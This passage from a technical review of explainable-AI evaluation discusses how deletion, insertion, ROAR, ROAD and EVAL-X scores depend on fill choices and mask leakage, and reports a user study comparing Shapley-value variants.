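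| Fill in the test | Deletion total, $x_1$ first | Deletion total, $x_2$ first | Shapley values with this fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.0 + 0 = 1.0 | 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 | (1.2, 1.0) |
| Noise | 2.5 + 2.0 = 4.5 | 1.7 + 2.0 = 3.7 | (−0.3, 0.5) |

The better ranking puts $x_1$ first when removed features are replaced with zeros, but $x_2$ first when they are replaced with noise, because replacing 0.4 with an average of 0.5 raises the output. The insertion test shows the same reversal. Putting $x_1$ first scores better with zeros (3.4 against 3.2) and worse with noise (3.9 against 4.7).

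Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that on linear models, filling with zeros favours methods that rank features by $\beta_i x_i$, including occlusion and integrated gradients. They also claim that if the test adds positive noise to the original values, the best ranking starts with the largest weight. The sign in this second claim seems wrong. Positive noise raises the output most where the weight is largest, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest deletion total. In the example, the totals are 6.9 with $x_2$ first and 7.9 with $x_1$ first. Their general conclusion still holds, since the two fills favour different rankings.

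When the model is non-linear, Shapley values computed with the deletion test's own fill don't necessarily score best on that test. Even then, the test's first step removes a single feature using that fill, just as leave-one-out does, so no ranking can beat leave-one-out with the same fill at that step.

### Eleven fills on one network

Picard and colleagues measured how much the choice of fill for removed pixels matters. They computed explanations with more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 photographs, and scored them with 11 fills, including black, a random colour, average colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled spatial frequencies.

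The deletion rankings changed greatly with the fill, so a researcher could choose a fill that made a favoured method look good. The insertion rankings were much steadier, but Picard and colleagues found a reason to distrust them. They measured how unusual each partly filled image was by the distance between its activations inside the network and those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly off-distribution images, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images close to the training data.

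The difference follows from where each test begins. Deletion starts with a complete photograph, and most of its total accumulates before the output has fallen far. Insertion starts with only fill, so a method does well if its top-ranked pixels quickly bring the network back to familiar input. The same methods may do this best under different fills, but that wouldn't show which pixels mattered in the original photograph. The insertion rankings were also less steady for a vision transformer tested with nine fills.

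A good fill should remove information and keep the image plausible. None of the fills tested did both, because those that lowered the network's class scores most also moved the images furthest from the training data. Some fills also showed clear missingness bias, leading the network to predict a class with high confidence even when they covered the whole image.

Inpainting can also prevent the deletion test from distinguishing between different rankings. Picard and colleagues show two rankings of the same image, one that selects scattered random pixels and one that selects a coherent region. A diffusion model fills in the removed pixels with much the same content in both cases, so the deletion scores are the same.

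### A fill made for one model

Picard and colleagues propose generating a separate fill for each network. An image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which is its position in the picture. They fix the strengths $r$ at their averages over the dataset, which keeps the image roughly natural in texture, and search for the phases $\varphi$ that minimise

$$\bigl\lVert h\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

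Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $h$ gives the activations that enter the network's last layer. If these activations are all zero, the class scores equal the last layer's constants, so the image provides no evidence for any class. The resulting images differ greatly between networks.

This fill achieved a better trade-off between removing information and staying plausible than the other fills, partly because of how it is constructed. Picard and colleagues used the class scores to measure how much information was removed, and driving the activations to zero removes the evidence from those scores. It also limits the distance to the nearest training image, their measure of plausibility, to about the size of the smallest activations in the training data. A fill that is neutral as a whole picture may stop being neutral when a piece of it sits next to part of a dog.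 Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search can get stuck in a poor solution. A better trade-off also isn't direct evidence that the resulting rankings of attribution methods are more accurate.

### Subtracting one order from the other

Removing the least important features first produces the same images as the insertion test, in reverse order. Stefan Blücher and two co-authors proposed in 2024 to combine the two removal orders in one score, the symmetric relevance gain:

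$$\text{SRG} = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion}.$$

The subtraction may be used because some effects of a fill lower both totals. For example, if a method ranks scattered pixels highest, the partly filled images have filled and original pixels interspersed, whichever pixels are filled first. The network's output then falls in both tests, which helps the method in deletion and hurts it in insertion. Subtracting one total from the other cancels much of this effect.

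According to Picard and colleagues, Blücher and his co-authors found that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the fill under deletion and insertion, and that combining the two scores made the ranking more consistent. But when Picard and colleagues computed the combined score for 12 methods and 10 fills, the ranking still depended on the fill. They call the improvement partial in one place, but elsewhere they say the combined score is as unstable as its two parts. They suspect that Blücher's team tested only fills that remove little information.

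The linear example shows why subtraction can't solve the whole problem. When the fill is zeros, the combined score is 2.4 for ranking $x_1$ first and 2.0 for ranking $x_2$ first. When the fill is noise, the scores are −0.6 and 1.0. Changing the fill reverses the preferred ranking in both tests. It raises the gap between the two rankings in one test's total and lowers it in the other's, so subtracting one total from the other adds the two shifts together instead of cancelling them.

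### Removing pixels and retraining

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) deals with unfamiliar images by training a new network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen share of each image's top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
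3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method.

A control experiment supports retraining the network on the altered pictures. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of complete ImageNet pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the original network's inability to handle the altered pictures, not from missing information.

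Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three image datasets and retrained five networks for every setting. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of an attribution map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

ROAR measures whether a new network can learn the task from the remaining pixels, which depends on the data and not on what the original network used. Suppose two columns are always equal and a model reads only the first. A correct explanation ranks that column highest, but after its removal a new model learns the same task from the other column and loses no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend removing several different fractions of the features, so that accuracy drops once all the copies are gone.

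They argue that when accuracy does drop, the original model very likely used the removed inputs. This inference can fail when the original model is poor. Suppose the correct label always equals $x_1$, while $x_2$ is an unrelated coin flip, and a faulty model returns $x_2$. The correct explanation ranks $x_2$ first, but a new model trained without $x_2$ is right every time, so ROAR gives that explanation the worst possible score. Removing $x_1$ leaves only the coin flip, so a false explanation that ranks $x_1$ first gets the best possible score.

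Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with artificial data that illustrate the same objection. Sixteen features share a strong noise term, and four of them also contain a weak signal about the label. When the other twelve were removed first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until removal reached the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues conclude that retraining correctly exposes a bad ranking. But a least-squares model gives weight to the twelve features because they help it subtract the shared noise. The original model's loss of accuracy therefore reflected its real dependence on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone.

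### When the mask reveals the class

ROAR removes different pixels from every image, so the new network can use the shape of the removed area to infer what was there. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object. When those pixels are removed, their position still reveals the answer to the new network, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

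They separate this leakage from the information in the pixels. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the filled image, and let $I$ denote mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reveals about another. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The test is supposed to measure $I(C; x' \mid M)$, which is the information the filled image adds for someone who already knows the mask. The mask's information, $I(C; M)$, distorts the result unless the last term offsets it. The last term is the information the mask adds for someone who has already seen the filled image. If the fill is a recognisable colour, the mask is visible in the image and this term is zero. In the left-or-right task, the remaining background adds 0 bits, the mask contains 1 bit and the last term is 0, so the filled image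 still contains the one bit needed to answer.

The leakage was large on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values from the pictures. With masks from one attribution method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete pictures.

ROAD (RemOve And Debias) uses a fill that is harder to recognise. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Neighbours may also be missing, so ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the exact averages.

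Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. They measured how well the two rankings agreed using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Averages of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
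| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD omits retraining because it hardly changed the rankings with the new fill. Evaluating one method then took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. ROAD also tests the original network, which avoids the main objection to ROAR, provided that the filled images are similar enough to those the network was trained on.

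Tests can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging neighbours restores most of a scattered set of removed pixels but can't restore a large hole. Tests therefore remove more information for a method that marks compact regions than for one that marks scattered pixels, even if both methods choose at random.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that both ROAR and ROAD favor attribution maps whose high-scoring pixels are clustered together. On photographs of 200 bird species, retrained networks kept 71% accuracy when half of each picture was removed as random single pixels, but only 28% when it was removed as one random rectangle. They then blurred attribution maps with a filter that used neither the model nor the pictures. Blurring improved average scores in 76 of 81 comparisons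 for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD.

Song and colleagues point out that blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more informative explanation. But blurring can also average out noise, so some of the blurred rankings may be better. The random rectangles are stronger evidence for a bias because they contain no information about the model.

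### An evaluator that cannot learn the code

Leakage is worse when a network learns to produce the explanations. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that jointly train a selector network, which sees the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor network, which has to name the class from those features. With one such method, L2X, the predictor identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel.

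One pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit. The selector had already recognised the digit and used the pixel's position as a code for it. A network retrained under ROAR can learn the same code, so ROAR can't be relied on to detect it.

The code can also hide a feature that matters. Suppose a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. The selector can use the blood test to choose which image to reveal, and reveal nothing else. The predictor then infers the test result from which image it received, and the blood test never appears in the explanation.

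Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, an evaluator trained to predict the label from randomly masked inputs. Each feature is visible with probability 1/2 regardless of the input, so the training masks are unrelated to the class and the evaluator can't learn to infer the class from them. At its optimum, the evaluator returns $p(y \mid x_S)$, like any classifier trained with random masks, so a single visible pixel contributes only the information in its own value.

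The evaluator is trained on the true labels, so it measures information about the label. Testing an explanation of a particular model requires a surrogate trained on that model's outputs instead. Because the training masks hide about half of the pixels, the evaluator also sees almost no images with only one visible pixel. The retraining tested against MCal has the same weakness. Drawing the number of visible features uniformly, as ViT Shapley does, would avoid this.

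### Eight kinds of Shapley value in front of analysts

A test with users doesn't need to remove features. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value by showing them to people who had to judge risky cases. Five used marginal removal, conditional removal, the product of marginals, uniform removal and a baseline of zero. The other three used a baseline of column averages, background cases with chosen model outputs, and altered cases that reach a different prediction.

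The study covered five tabular datasets, including real card payments, and two models for each. The 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases in total. Only five were professional fraud analysts, though 25 had experience with Shapley values. They saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short generated reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", though some cases came without an explanation. They decided whether each case was risky, rated their confidence and marked any explanation as clear or confusing. They didn't know which kind of Shapley value they were seeing.

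In the following table, the baseline for clarity is the average explanation, and the baseline for confidence and accuracy is cases with no explanation. An odds ratio above 1 means a better result than the baseline.

| Removal rule | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of marginals | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
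| Baseline of column averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Baseline of zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

Participants found explanations from the product of marginals clearest. If they called the average explanation clear 60% of the time, its odds ratio of 1.52 would correspond to about 70%. The zero baseline's odds ratio of 0.57 would correspond to about 46%. The product of marginals was reliably above average, but its small lead over ordinary marginal removal could be due to chance. It also creates some of the least realistic inputs of any removal rule, because it breaks the relations among the absent features too, so the clearest explanations here did not come from the most realistic inputs.

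The zero baseline had the best average deletion score of the eight baselines, but participants found it the most confusing. If the deletion test also replaced removed features with zeros, the good score was partly circular. Participants may have been confused because explanations with a zero baseline compare a 70-year-old client with one aged zero. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that none of the standard measures they checked was associated with higher clarity or confidence.

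No kind of explanation reliably improved participants' accuracy, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain or loss. Several kinds made participants more confident, and explanations based on conditional removal did so the most. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that people may trust a model's score more without making better decisions.

The comparison doesn't isolate the removal rule as fully as intended. The attributions came from a trained network, as in FastSHAP, to save time. The network's top feature matched the top feature from a slow Kernel SHAP calculation in 82% of cases for the product of marginals, but in only 63% for conditional removal. Participants who judged the conditional explanations therefore often saw less accurate estimates of them.
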